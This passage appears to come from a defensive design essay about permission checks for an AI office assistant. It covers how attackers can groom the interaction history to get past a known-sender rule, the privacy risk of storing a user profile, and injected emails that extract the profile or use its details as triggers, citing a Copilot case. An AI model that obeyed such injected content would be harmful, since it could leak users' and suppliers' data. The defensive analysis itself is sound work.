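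Unusual requests are often genuine, because firms hire new auditors and suppliers change banks. A rule that blocked everything unfamiliar would obstruct some of the office manager's most important work. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that overly tight limits can make an assistant less helpful in ways that tests for violations don't measure. Holding an unusual action is usually better than rejecting it. Holding an email to a genuine new auditor delays it briefly, while releasing one by mistake could expose every supplier's bank details.

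### Attackers who shape the history

An attacker can also try to change what looks normal for the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that someone who influences early interactions may shift what the assistant thinks it has been delegated to do, then ask for more later. With a known-sender rule, one harmless exchange could be enough. If a stranger asks about office hours and the assistant replies, the office manager now appears to have written to that address before.

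Software can make this harder by counting only messages that she wrote or approved, not those the assistant sent on its own. It could also require several exchanges over some months. A patient attacker might still meet these conditions, particularly by posing as a customer, so familiarity should at most remove one warning. It should not give the sender access to invoices that her request doesn't cover.

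### The privacy of the profile

A record of what is normal for someone is itself sensitive. To recognise an unusual payment or email, a system might store whom the office manager pays, when she works and which colleagues she trusts. An intruder who obtained it would have most of what they needed for a personalised attack. Systems that predict permission decisions may need even more personal information. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a study, designed to inform such systems, that covered users' demographics and privacy consciousness as well as the situation.

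A simple rule can also reveal information about the user's contacts. Google warns that with the known-sender setting, someone who sends an invitation might learn that they aren't in the user's contacts.

Many checks don't need a detailed profile, though. Software can check whether the office manager has written to an address before by searching her sent folder when the question arises and returning only yes or no. It doesn't have to keep a separate history or pass one to the model. If the profile were in the model's context, an injection could ask the assistant to disclose it, or could use one of its details as a trigger, as Rehberger's email to three Copilot users did with their names.
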